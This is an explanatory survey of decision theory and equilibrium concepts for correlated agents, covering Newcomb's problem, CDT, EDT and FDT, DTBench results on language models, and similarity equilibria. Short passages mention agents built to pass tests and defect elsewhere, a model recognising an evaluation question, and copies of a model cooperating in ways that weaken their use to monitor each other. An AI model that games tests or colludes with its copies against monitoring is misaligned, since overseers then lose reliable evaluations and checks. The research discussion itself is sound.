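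The players must also be sure that the code they read is the code that will run. If Row can publish FairBot and secretly run a program that always defects, Column learns nothing useful from reading the published code. The same problem arises if an agent's owner can change its instructions at the last minute, or if players can only test the agent on examples, since a designer could make it behave well on the test cases and defect on everything else. Publishing code therefore helps only if players can verify the parts of the running agent that determine whether it cooperates.

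Program equilibrium also leaves the strategic reasoning to the designers. Conitzer and Oesterheld would like agents to work out for themselves that they can use programs such as the simulating one. That may require a different way of evaluating choices. As Critch points out, FairBot benefits from cooperating because the other program predicts this from FairBot's code before FairBot acts. An agent that considered only what its action would cause would defect. An agent using evidential decision theory (EDT) would also consider what its action reveals about the other program's prediction, and one using functional decision theory (FDT) would consider the reasoning that both the action and the prediction depend on.

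## Decision theories for agents whose choices are correlated

The test for a Nash equilibrium holds the other players' strategies fixed while one player considers a change. This is the right test for players who choose independently. If Row switches from cooperation to defection, the switch does not affect Column and gives Row no new information about Column's choice. But suppose Column is a copy of Row, running the same code on the same input. Row's switch still does not affect Column, but if Row defects, Row can be almost certain that Column defects too. Decision theorists, who study how an agent should evaluate its options, disagree about whether Row should take this into account.

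In the running dilemma, a player gets 1 − c_i + 2c_j. The equilibrium test holds c_j fixed, so cooperating lowers the payoff by 1. If c_j always equals c_i, the payoff becomes 1 + c_i, and cooperating raises it by 1. Both calculations use the same selfish payoff. The only difference is whether Column's choice stays fixed or matches Row's when Row's options are compared.

Software is easy to copy, so an autonomous agent is more likely than a person to interact with a copy of itself. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that different people may each use a copy, or a near-copy, of the same agent to act for them.

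### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers usually approach the question through a thought experiment that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor with a good record has already examined you and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone.

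The argument for taking both boxes is that their contents can no longer change, so taking both brings $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds. The argument for taking only the opaque box is that people who do so usually find a million dollars in it, while people who take both usually find it empty. In a 2020 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 39% favoured taking both boxes and 31% taking one.

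The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the Prisoner's Dilemma is "two Newcomb Problems side by side, one per prisoner". In the running dilemma, each player in effect faces a transparent box that holds 1 and an opaque box that holds 2 if the other player cooperates and nothing otherwise. Taking only the opaque box yields 2 or 0, the payoffs for cooperating, while taking both yields 3 or 1, the payoffs for defecting.

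The prisoner's dilemma has no predictor, but Lewis held that Newcomb's problem does not need one. It needs only an opaque box whose contents the player's choice gives evidence about but does not affect. If the two prisoners are similar, each one's choice likewise gives evidence about the other's without affecting it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis concluded that Newcomb problems are not so unusual.

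Woodward (2006) rejects the comparison in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, and the philosophers Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez have also argued that the two puzzles differ significantly. The payoffs match, but a payoff table doesn't show what the players believe. If Row faces a stranger whose choice is unrelated to Row's, then Row's choice is no evidence about what the opaque box contains, and the argument for taking one box no longer applies. Lewis's argument therefore covers dilemmas between players who regard their own choices as evidence about each other's, which includes copies but not every pair of prisoners.

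### Three ways to evaluate a choice

Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an act by what it would cause. Evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates an act by how good the outcome is expected to be, given that the agent chooses it. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes the two rules in the notation of statistics. With U for the agent's payoff and A for its act,

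`EDT: choose the a with the highest E(U | A = a)`

`CDT: choose the a with the highest E(U(a))`

E(U | A = a) is the average payoff in the cases where the agent does a. E(U(a)) is the average payoff if something from outside set the act to a and changed only what the act causes. Both averages reflect the agent's own beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the same difference in terms of probabilities: an outcome's probability depends on the option, and CDT takes this dependence to be causal.

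*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed a third rule. Functional decision theory (FDT) treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, which may be computed in several places at once. An FDT agent chooses the output that would yield the best outcome. When it considers a different output, it assumes that the output would also differ wherever another agent runs or predicts the function.

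In a prisoner's dilemma between exact copies, a CDT agent assigns some probability q to the copy cooperating. Its own act cannot change q, so it compares expected payoffs of 2q for cooperating and 1 + 2q for defecting, and defects. An EDT agent treats its choice as evidence of the copy's, so it expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and cooperates. An FDT agent also cooperates, because it reasons that both players run the function it is now computing and that the function's output determines both choices.

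| Theory | What the agent allows to vary with its choice | Expected payoff from cooperating | Expected payoff from defecting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | What the act causes | 2q | 1 + 2q | Defect |
| EDT | Everything the act is evidence about | 2 | 1 | Cooperate |
| FDT | The function's output everywhere, and its effects | 2 | 1 | Cooperate |

In Newcomb's problem with a reliable predictor, CDT agents take both boxes, while EDT and FDT agents take one. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes all three theories with one kind of diagram. An ordinary causal graph has arrows from causes to effects. A mechanised graph also has a variable for the rule behind each decision, so it can represent two copies of an agent that share a rule even though neither copy's act affects the other's.

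None of these agents cares about the copy's payoff. An altruist, by contrast, counts the other player's payoff at a weight w. Cooperating lowers the altruist's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, so the altruist cooperates if w is above 1/2, even with a stranger. An EDT agent cooperates with its copy because it expects 2 instead of 1 for itself, and it defects against a stranger. It also defects if it has already seen the copy cooperate, because its own choice is then no longer evidence about the copy's choice. Two EDT agents that cooperated would each want to reconsider once their choices were announced, so mutual cooperation between them fails Holt and Roth's announcement test.

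### How much similarity is enough

Copies are an extreme case. Let a be the probability that the other player cooperates if I cooperate, and b the probability that the other cooperates if I defect. An EDT agent expects 2a from cooperating and 3b + (1 − b) = 1 + 2b from defecting, so it cooperates when

`a − b > 1/2`

The difference a − b measures the agents' similarity, meaning how strongly one agent's choice is evidence about the other's. If the other player matches my choice with probability m whatever I choose, then a = m and b = 1 − m. The condition becomes 2m − 1 > 1/2, so m must be above 3/4.

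The threshold depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector got 5 instead of 3, the matching probability would have to exceed 5/6. In Newcomb's problem the possible gain is a thousand times the sacrifice, so a − b needs to exceed only 0.001, and any predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time is good enough.

Agents can often make the same choice without being similar in this sense. Suppose two agents come from a population that cooperates about 95% of the time, with a = 0.95 and b = 0.90. They choose alike in about 91% of games, but mostly because nearly everyone cooperates. Their similarity is only 0.05, so an EDT agent would defect.

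Copies of a language model raise a related difficulty, because such models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose two copies with the same prompt each cooperate with probability p and draw their random numbers separately. If an agent knows p, its own choice gives it no further information about the other's. If it does not know p, its choice is evidence about p. An agent that considers all values of p equally likely has a = 2/3 and b = 1/3, which is too little similarity to favor cooperation. An agent that thinks p is either 0.95 or 0.05, with equal probability, has a = 0.905 and b = 0.095, which is more than enough. If an FDT agent's function outputs p, both copies cooperate with whatever probability it selects. The expected payoff is 1 − p + 2p = 1 + p, so it selects p = 1.

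### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reached a similar conclusion in 1983 without assuming that the players are copies. He reasoned that perfectly rational players in a symmetric game will all arrive at the same answer. If they know this, each should choose whatever would be best if everyone chose it. He called this reasoning superrationality, and it leads players to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

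Hofstadter tried the idea on 20 friends. Each chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied in a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other 19. Two cooperators got $3 each, and two defectors got $1 each. If only one of the pair defected, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Fourteen friends defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. If all 20 had cooperated, each would have earned $57.

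The result shows how much the argument depends on everyone reasoning alike. Each cooperator met 5 cooperators among 19 opponents, and each defector met 6. A friend's choice was therefore no evidence that others would choose the same, and an EDT agent who knew this would have defected. People who are alike may do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments in which twins cooperated more than strangers, although nothing suggests that this argument was the reason.

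Superrational players sometimes have to randomise, because the best common choice may be a mixed strategy. The experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, for example, has two identical roads, and the best common choice is to toss a fair coin between them. An even split would be slightly faster, but identical agents cannot guarantee one.

### Dominance and the question of who gets rich

The argument for taking both boxes, and for defecting against a copy, is that the choice is dominant, meaning it is better by a fixed amount whatever the other party has done. Critics usually ask people who accept this argument, "If you're so rational, why aren't you rich?" Suppose 100 people take one box, 100 take both, and the predictor correctly predicts the choices of 90 people in each group.

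| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people who take one box | 90 get $1,000,000 | 10 get nothing | $900,000 |
| 100 people who take both boxes | 10 get $1,001,000 | 90 get $1,000 | $101,000 |

In both columns, people who take both boxes get $1,000 more than people who take only the opaque box when its contents are the same. Yet on average, two-boxers get about $800,000 less than one-boxers. Defenders of CDT reply that the predictor has given better opportunities to people who choose badly. Someone who leaves with $1,000 never had a chance at the million, and would have left with nothing by taking one box. Defenders can say the same of a CDT agent that gets 1 against its copy, since it would have gotten 0 by cooperating while the copy defected.

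This reply is consistent, but it does not help a designer who expects an agent to meet copies of itself, because two CDT agents predictably get 1 each and two EDT agents get 2 each. A defender of CDT compares two choices in the same circumstances, while the critic compares the results of two kinds of agent, whose circumstances differ because the agents do. Sjölander complains that philosophers often say one decision theory performs better without saying what they mean, and proposes to compare average payoffs when a whole population follows each theory. A measure of this kind favours EDT in the dilemma between copies. But it changes the theory that both players follow, so it does not settle what one of them should do.

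Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, defends CDT by asking how the predictor works. A predictor could use ordinary statistical patterns to do better than chance, which is all EDT needs to recommend taking one box. To take an invented example, older people might take one box more often than younger people, and the predictor might go by age alone. Taking one box would then forfeit $1,000 without changing the prediction. Neal concludes that taking both boxes is rational in such realistic cases, and that defecting is rational in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

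Neal thinks nearly perfect prediction is different because it would require simulating the participant's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, participants cannot tell whether they are real or simulated. A simulated participant's choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, so a CDT agent that wants the real participant to be rich would take one box.

The same reasoning works in the running dilemma if Column simulates Row and copies what the simulation does. Suppose Row assigns probability s to being the simulation. Cooperating then causes the real Row to gain 2 if Row is the simulation, and to lose 1 if it is not. A CDT agent should therefore cooperate if 2s > 1 − s, that is, if s > 1/3. But ordinary copies that choose at the same time do not simulate each other, so Neal's argument gives a CDT agent no reason to cooperate with an ordinary copy.

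### Whether the argument from copies is a fallacy

The game theorist Ken Binmore calls the argument for cooperating with a twin a fallacy. The argument assumes that two identical rational players must choose alike, so the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and both players prefer mutual cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1994 book by Binmore for an extended rebuttal.

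Binmore objects that this gets the order of reasoning wrong. Rational players choose alike because each works out which choice is rational, so the matching is a result of the analysis and cannot be one of its premises. If defection is the rational choice, both players defect and still choose alike. If something outside the players forced their choices to match, they could not choose independently, and the game would not be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

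The objection is strong against Hofstadter, who derived the matching from the players' rationality, but weaker against the evidential argument for copies. Two copies of a program choose alike because they run the same code, whether or not that code is rational. An EDT agent also does not have to assume that different choices are impossible. It still cooperates with an agent that matches it only 80% of the time, and in that game all four outcomes can occur.

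Whether a game between copies is really a "Prisoner's Dilemma" matters less, because a designer whose agents meet copies of themselves must choose how they behave either way. The objection also does not settle the original disagreement, because someone who thinks that only the effects of an act should count will defect against a copy however the two came to be alike.

### Cases that seem to count against EDT and FDT

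The best-known objection to EDT is the smoking lesion problem. In the usual version, smoking is pleasant and harmless, but a genetic lesion causes both a tendency to smoke and cancer. Smokers therefore get cancer more often, though quitting would not protect them, which statisticians call confounding. The table of box-takers also describes this problem if a full box stands for good health and the extra $1,000 for the pleasure of smoking. But here most people think the comparison within each column is the right one, so a person who enjoys smoking should smoke. An EDT agent seems bound to abstain, because abstaining is better news about its health.

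Defenders of EDT answer with the "tickle defence". The lesion presumably works by giving people a desire to smoke, and a person can notice that desire. Among people who have it, those who smoke are no more likely to have the lesion than those who abstain. An EDT agent that knows its own desires therefore smokes. The defence is harder to apply to a dilemma between copies. An agent may notice an early inclination to cooperate, but the copy has the same inclination and may abandon it for the same reasons, so the agent's final choice is still evidence about the copy's.

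EDT and FDT can recommend different actions when a correlation does not come from shared reasoning. Suppose two agents of unrelated design use the same faulty software library, which makes both likely to defect on some days. An EDT agent that cannot detect the fault may cooperate because it treats its own cooperation as good evidence that the library is working and that the other agent will cooperate. An FDT agent defects because the other agent neither runs the same decision function nor predicts its output.

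They also disagree about a problem called XOR blackmail, in which a company may face a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A perfect predictor who knows whether the scandal is real sends a letter demanding $100 million in exactly two cases: the scandal is false and the company would pay, or the scandal is real and the company would refuse. A company that receives the letter and pays can be sure there is no scandal. Paying costs $100 million and refusing is correlated with losing $150 million, so an EDT agent pays.

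The payment does not prevent anything. If a scandal has a 1% chance of being real, a company that always pays loses $100 million in 99% of cases and $150 million in the rest, or $100.5 million on average. A company that always refuses loses $1.5 million on average. FDT and CDT agents refuse. An EDT agent would also commit to refusing if it could do so before any letter came, as a defender of EDT can point out, but this means the agent does better when it does not use EDT to decide after reading the letter.

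FDT has its clearest advantage over CDT and EDT in a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a hitchhiker stranded in the desert and will offer a ride only after predicting that the hitchhiker will pay on reaching town. A CDT or EDT agent would have nothing to gain by paying once in town, so a driver who predicts well leaves it in the desert. An FDT agent would pay, so the driver rescues it.

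The running dilemma has the same structure if Column moves first, predicts Row's response accurately, and cooperates only if Row would cooperate in return. A CDT or EDT agent playing Row would defect after seeing Column cooperate, for a payoff of 3. Column foresees this and defects, so both get 1. An FDT agent would cooperate after seeing Column cooperate, so Column cooperates and both get 2.

Ignoring what has already happened can also look like a serious mistake. In a case that the philosopher William MacAskill published in 2019, you must take one of two boxes. The right box costs $100. The left box is free, but a predictor put a bomb in it if it predicted that you would take the right one. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. It has left a note saying that there is a bomb in the left box, and you know the note is true. An FDT agent takes the left box and dies. Defenders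 of FDT accept this, because such an agent would almost never face a bomb and would save $100 in all the other cases. MacAskill objects that someone who knows about the bomb is already in one of the rare cases and gains nothing from the others.

FDT is also hard to apply in practice because there is no agreed test for when two agents compute the same function. It is unclear whether one language model with two different prompts counts as one function or two, or what an agent should assume about its near-copies when it imagines giving a different output. An EDT agent needs only the probabilities a and b, which its designer might estimate from records of how such agents have behaved.

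### What learning methods produce

Few designers write a decision theory into an agent. They train the agent, and the training method determines how it treats correlation between its choices and those of other agents. As Conitzer and Oesterheld note, the philosophical literature gives little guidance on how to build an agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT).

Many reinforcement learners are value-based, meaning they estimate the average reward of each action and come to favour the one with the highest estimate. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied such learners where rewards depend on the learner's policy (the probability with which it chooses each action). They proved that these learners can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one where every action the learner might take is best given that the environment is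 responding to that policy.

Suppose a learner cooperates with probability p and plays a copy that uses the same p but randomises separately. The learner gets 2p on average when it cooperates and 1 + 2p when it defects. Defection earns 1 more at every value of p, so the only ratifiable policy is to always defect. The learner ends up behaving like a CDT agent, although it has no concept of causation.

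The result changes if the copies share their random numbers and so always take the same action. The learner then gets 2 whenever it cooperates and 1 whenever it defects, so it learns to cooperate. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) describes experiments of this general kind, in which unmodified reinforcement learners learned to take the actions with the highest expected payoff in versions of Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Conitzer and Oesterheld list that work among methods that lead to EDT-like behaviour.

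Designers can also have an agent evaluate whole policies instead of single actions. The learner's expected payoff is 1 − p + 2q, where p is the probability that it cooperates and q is the probability that its copy does. If q stays fixed while the learner adjusts p, the payoff falls as p rises, and the learner moves towards defection. If q always equals p, the payoff is 1 + p, and the learner moves towards cooperation. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the result by Bell and colleagues as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. It tests an agent that plans for the worst of the possibilities it considers, using simple choice problems that include Newcomb-like ones.

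Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on tests of the company's models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, mentions arguments that reinforcement learning may push language models towards CDT. One common training method samples a group of answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose 16 copies answer the running dilemma, 8 of them cooperate, and each answer's score is its average payoff against the other 15. Cooperators score 14/15, or about 0.93, and defectors score 31/15, or about 2.07. Defectors score higher in any mixed group, so the method reinforces defection even though a group of cooperators would score 2 each.

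A human or automated overseer can change which decision theory determines an agent's choice. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) considers an agent that tries to maximise a score from an overseer. The agent's behaviour can then depend on its own decision theory and on the one the overseer uses to calculate the score. Suppose the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, and the overseer sees only the agent's action and scores it by evidential decision theory. Cooperating then causes a score of 2 and defecting a score of 1, so even an agent that follows causal decision theory cooperates. If the overseer instead waits for the result and awards the actual payoff, the agent's own theory determines its choice.

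### What language models favour

DTBench is a set of 537 multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, a team at the AI safety group Redwood Research created the benchmark, and Oesterheld wrote the vast majority of the questions. Of the 537 questions, 407 measure capability, such as whether a model can identify what CDT would recommend in a given scenario. These have correct answers, and random guessing would score 40%. The other 130 measure attitudes, such as whether a model recommends taking one box.

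Oesterheld and co-authors presented the questions in a 2024 paper and found that models that scored higher on the capability questions gave answers more in line with EDT on the attitude questions. Anthropic repeated the test on its recent models and found the same correlation. Both scores also rose when the models had more computing time to reason before answering.

This does not show that EDT is correct. More capable models may have learned more from texts that favour one side, or may be better at guessing which answer the question's author prefers. The attitude questions also measure agreement only with CDT and EDT, so they cannot distinguish support for EDT from support for FDT where the two recommend the same choice.

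Anthropic read the reasoning of Mythos 5, which mentioned FDT in most transcripts when it could think for longest. In 102 transcripts, the model worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them it concluded that FDT agreed with EDT, and it always chose that answer. In the other 12 it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT instead, and it followed FDT in 10. Anthropic suggests that the models may be moving towards FDT, which agrees with EDT on most of the questions. The evidence is limited because the company had no expert labels for what FDT recommends.

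The wording of a question can also reveal the answer its author might expect. The 2024 paper reports that models' attitudes were consistent across question types, which suggests that the results do not depend on a single phrasing. But one question introduced XOR blackmail as a problem "from the literature". Mythos 5 recognised it, recalled that Yudkowsky and Soares argue for refusing to pay, named refusal as "the expected answer" and chose it. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested may have affected its answer.

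Models' stated attitudes may not predict how they play. The newer models that Tewolde and colleagues tested almost always defected in a single dilemma, although they often faced other models rather than copies of themselves. If models do act on EDT or FDT, copies could cooperate without exchanging a message. Anthropic points out that other agents might then find it easier to cooperate with these models, but that using them to monitor their own copies might also be harder.

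## Equilibrium concepts that drop the assumption of independent choices

A decision theory is a rule for a single agent. It does not determine what happens when several agents who use it interact, because each agent's choice also depends on its beliefs about the others. Suppose Row follows evidential decision theory (EDT) and thinks Column is 90% likely to cooperate if Row cooperates, but 10% likely to if Row defects. Row therefore cooperates, expecting a payoff of 1.8. If Column thinks the two choices are unrelated, Column defects, and Row gets 0 despite applying EDT correctly, because its beliefs about Column were false.

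An equilibrium concept requires players' beliefs to fit what the players actually do. This requirement is harder to meet when choices may be correlated, because each player then needs beliefs about what the other would do if the player chose differently, and play may never test those beliefs. For example, if two agents always cooperate, nobody observes whether one would defect when the other does. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have dealt with this problem in different ways.

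### Dependency equilibria

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced dependency equilibria in 2003 to show how cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma could be rational. A dependency equilibrium is a probability distribution over the players' joint actions in which every action a player might take maximises that player's conditional expected payoff. *Nash conditional independence curve* (2022) defines the conditional expected payoff of an action as the player's expected payoff given that the player has chosen it. An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) maximises the same quantity, but in a dependency equilibrium a single distribution has to meet this condition for all the players at once.

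The following distribution is an example for the running dilemma.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| Row defects | 12.5% | 37.5% |

When Row cooperates, Column also cooperates 75% of the time, so Row expects a payoff of 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. When Row defects, Column cooperates 25% of the time, so Row expects 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5. Both actions are equally good for Row, and the same holds for Column.

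This is not a correlated equilibrium. If a mediator told a player to cooperate, that player would think the other player 75% likely to cooperate, and would expect 2.5 from defecting instead. This calculation keeps the probability at 75% when the player considers disobeying, whereas in Spohn's it drops to 25%.

There are many more dependency equilibria. For any probability m between 0 and 1, there is one in which each player cooperates with probability m and expects a payoff of 1 + m, so every payoff between 1 and 2 is possible. In this equilibrium, the probability that both players cooperate is m(1 + m)/2, and the probability that a given player cooperates alone is m(1 − m)/2.

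If nobody ever defects, the conditional payoff of defecting is undefined, because calculating it would require dividing by zero. Spohn handles such cases as limits. Suppose both players cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε. However small ε is, a player's expected payoff is 2 given that they cooperate and 1 given that they defect, so constant mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium. Mutual defection is also one, as the limit of independent choices in which cooperation becomes increasingly rare. But one player cannot always exploit the other in a dependency equilibrium, because the victim gets 0 and would get at least 1 by defecting.

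According to *Dependency equilibria* (2024), Spohn's concept suggests that the players' actions influence each other in a causal loop. Such a loop is hard to accept when two agents choose at the same time without contact. Someone who accepts EDT can keep the definition without the loop by treating each action as evidence about the other.

The number of dependency equilibria is a bigger problem. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) notes that a typical game's Nash equilibria are isolated points, while its dependency equilibria form a high-dimensional set. The paper studies intermediate concepts, in which some players' choices depend on each other and other players choose independently. The treatment of limits in the definition is also open to debate. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) shows that Spohn's definition includes every Nash equilibrium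 of a game with two players and two actions, but that a slightly stricter definition does not. *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria* (2022) quotes Spohn's warning that computing dependency equilibria "seems to be a messy business".

A designer would also have trouble using the concept, because the correlation between the players' choices is part of the solution, and the definition doesn't connect it to how the two agents work. In the table, the correlation is exactly the amount that makes both actions equally good.

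### Kantian equilibrium

The economist John Roemer proposed Kantian equilibrium in 2010. It takes its name from the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. In a Kantian equilibrium, no player would gain if everyone changed strategy in the same way, whereas in a Nash equilibrium, no player would gain by changing strategy alone. That is the only difference between the two concepts, and players in both care only about their own payoffs.

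In a symmetric game, each player can look for the strategy they would most like everyone to use. If both players in the running dilemma cooperate with probability p, each expects a payoff of 1 + p, which is highest when p = 1, so the equilibrium is mutual cooperation. Hofstadter's superrational players reach the same answer, but Roemer does not need Hofstadter's claim that rational players must all think alike.

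The meaning of "the same way" is less clear when the players differ. In Roemer's main version, everyone multiplies their contribution by the same factor, while in another, everyone adds the same amount. Suppose two firms contribute data to a shared database, and each unit is worth 1 to each firm. Contributing x units costs the first firm x²/2 and the second firm 2x².

| | First firm contributes | Second firm contributes | First firm's payoff | Second firm's payoff |
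|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.125 |
| Kantian, same factor | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| Kantian, same amount | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

In the second row, if both firms multiplied their contributions by r, each would get 2.25r − 1.125r², which is highest at r = 1. Both Kantian outcomes are efficient, in that no other contributions would help one firm without hurting the other. With a common factor, the first firm gets the whole improvement over the Nash equilibrium, while with a common amount, the second firm gets all of it and the first does worse than in the Nash equilibrium. Two firms that both want to reason in Roemer's way would still have to agree on which version to use, and each would prefer a different one.

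### Team reasoning

In team reasoning, which the economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed from the 1990s onwards, each player asks what "we" should do, finds the combination of actions that is best for the group, and does their own part in it. A Kantian player, by contrast, is still an individual who compares their own payoffs. In the stag hunt, team reasoning leads both players to hunt the stag, whereas both hunting hares is also a Nash equilibrium. In the running dilemma, it leads both players to cooperate if the group cares about the total payoff.

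A team can also give its members different roles. For example, it can split drivers evenly between two identical roads, whereas Kantian drivers, like superrational ones, would each toss a coin. The team's plan works only if the drivers know who is in which half.

Sugden and Bacharach both recognised that people do not always reason as a team. Sugden held that players have reason to do their part only if they can expect the others to do theirs. Bacharach thought that whether a player reasons as a team member depends on how that player happens to see the situation, and he studied players who each do so only with some probability.

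In the running dilemma, this uncertainty would not matter to a team reasoner who wanted the highest total payoff, because cooperating adds 1 to the total even if the other player is certain to defect. But such a player is willing to be exploited for the good of the group. This kind of team reasoning changes the agent's aim as well as its way of reasoning, so it does not explain why an agent that pursues only its own payoff should cooperate.

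### The similarity equilibrium

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, proposed an equilibrium concept that allows for degrees of similarity. It applies to symmetric games in which all the players use the same strategy s. A player who considers switching to another strategy s' assumes that each other player will make the same switch with probability b and otherwise keep to s. The players are in a similarity equilibrium if no switch looks profitable on this assumption. With two players, and with u(x, y) for the payoff from playing x against y, the condition is that for every s',

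`u(s, s) ≥ b·u(s', s') + (1 − b)·u(s', s)`

If b is 0, only the last term remains on the right, and the condition is the one for a Nash equilibrium. If b is 1, the condition becomes u(s, s) ≥ u(s', s'), so the players must use the best common strategy, as in a Kantian equilibrium of a symmetric game.

In the running dilemma, suppose both players defect and one considers cooperating. With probability b the other switches too and the first gets 2. Otherwise the first gets 0, so the average is 2b. If both cooperate and one considers defecting, that player gets 1 with probability b and 3 otherwise, for an average of 3 − 2b.

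| b | Payoff from leaving mutual defection, where staying gives 1 | Payoff from leaving mutual cooperation, where staying gives 2 | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | Mutual defection |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.5 | Mutual defection |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | Both |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Mutual cooperation |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Mutual cooperation |

Mutual defection is stable when b is at most 1/2, and mutual cooperation is stable when b is at least 1/2, the same threshold as for a single EDT agent. There is only one equilibrium except at b = 1/2, where every mixed strategy shared by both players is also stable. This is a clear advantage over Spohn's concept, and it comes from treating the similarity as a given fact about the players.

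The threshold is the cost of cooperating divided by the benefit to the other player. If cooperation still cost 1 but gave the other player 5 or 10 instead of 2, the threshold would fall to 1/5 or 1/10. A rule of the same form appears in biology. William Hamilton showed that a gene for helping relatives can spread if the benefit, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the cost.

Similarity can also remove a bad equilibrium from a game that already has a good one. In the stag hunt, a hunter considering leaving the hare equilibrium expects 2b from hunting stag, compared with 1 from hunting hare. The hare equilibrium is therefore unstable when b is above 1/2, while the stag equilibrium is stable at every b.

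Unlike a Nash equilibrium, a similarity equilibrium does not always exist. Consider a small Traveler's Dilemma with claims from 2 to 5 and a bonus of 2. If both players claim 2, raising the claim to 5 yields 5 if the other player does the same and 0 otherwise, so a player gains by raising when b is above 2/5. If both claim 5, undercutting to 4 yields 4 if the other does the same and 6 otherwise, so a player gains by undercutting when b is below 1/2. The same threshold applies to undercutting by 1 from 4 or from 3. When b is between 2/5 and 1/2, therefore, no shared claim is an equilibrium, and Kundu and colleagues prove that there is no equilibrium in mixed strategies either. They also prove that every game with two players and two actions each has an equilibrium at every b.

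In the program games of *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, designers choose in advance how their agents will react to a difference score, whereas here the agents themselves reason from the score. Kundu and colleagues offer the concept mainly as a description of how language models reason, and do not try to settle whether an ideally rational agent would reason the same way. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) would not reason this way. If b reflects only a correlation, it would defect whatever the value of b.

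### What happens as players are added

For n players with the same similarity b, Kundu and colleagues prove a lower limit on what each gets in any similarity equilibrium:

`payoff ≥ best common payoff − R·(1 − b^(n−1))`

R is the difference between the player's highest and lowest possible payoffs in the game. In the proof, a player considers switching to the best common strategy. With probability b^(n−1), all n − 1 others switch too, and the player gets the best common payoff. Otherwise, the player's payoff is lower by at most R. Since switching cannot be profitable in equilibrium, the equilibrium payoff must be at least as high as the expected payoff from switching.

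The guarantee weakens quickly as the group grows. With b = 0.9, two players can lose at most 10% of R, but ten players can lose up to 61%, and with 100 players the guarantee is almost worthless.

How much the size of the group really matters depends on the game. If it takes all ten hunters to catch a stag, a hunter who considers leaving the hare equilibrium expects 2b⁹, which is more than 1 only if b is above about 0.93. In a public goods game, each contribution is useful by itself. A contributor gives up 1 point, gets back r/n of it, and expects b times r/n from each of the other players. Contributing is then the only equilibrium if

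`b > (n − r) / (r(n − 1))`

With a multiplier of 1.5, the similarity threshold is 1/2 for three players, 0.63 for ten and 0.66 for a hundred, and it never exceeds 2/3. Agents with a similarity above 2/3 would leave the bad equilibrium of this public goods game however large the group is. In a large hunting party, members would leave the hare equilibrium only if they were nearly identical. If the party is already hunting the stag, its members have no reason to stop, whatever their similarity.

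Groups may also contain both copies and strangers. In the three-player game, everyone contributing is stable only if each player's similarities to the other two add up to at least 1. Two exact copies meet this condition even if the third player is unlike them, but the third player does not meet it and would stop contributing. The definition covers only outcomes in which everyone uses the same strategy, so it does not settle whether the two copies should keep contributing after the third stops.

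### Agents that predict their own actions

The similarity equilibrium takes b as given. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe agents that could learn such a number. A standard Bayesian agent has hypotheses about its environment but treats its own choices as coming from outside that environment. "Embedded" agents have hypotheses about whole universes that include themselves, so they predict their own actions along with everything else, which the researchers call self-prediction. Language models do something similar, since one predictive model covers both their own outputs and what they observe.

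An agent that predicts its own actions can form coupled beliefs, in which its action is evidence about other agents. Each hypothesis the agent considers has the players choosing independently, but the agent does not know which hypothesis is true, and its own action raises the probability it assigns to some of them.

In one of the researchers' examples, two such agents play the running dilemma repeatedly. Each cares only about the current round, so the threat of retaliation does not affect its choice. Each thinks the other is either an exact copy or a stranger who chooses independently. Cooperating is better if the probability that the other is a copy is above 1/2, so this probability takes the place of b.

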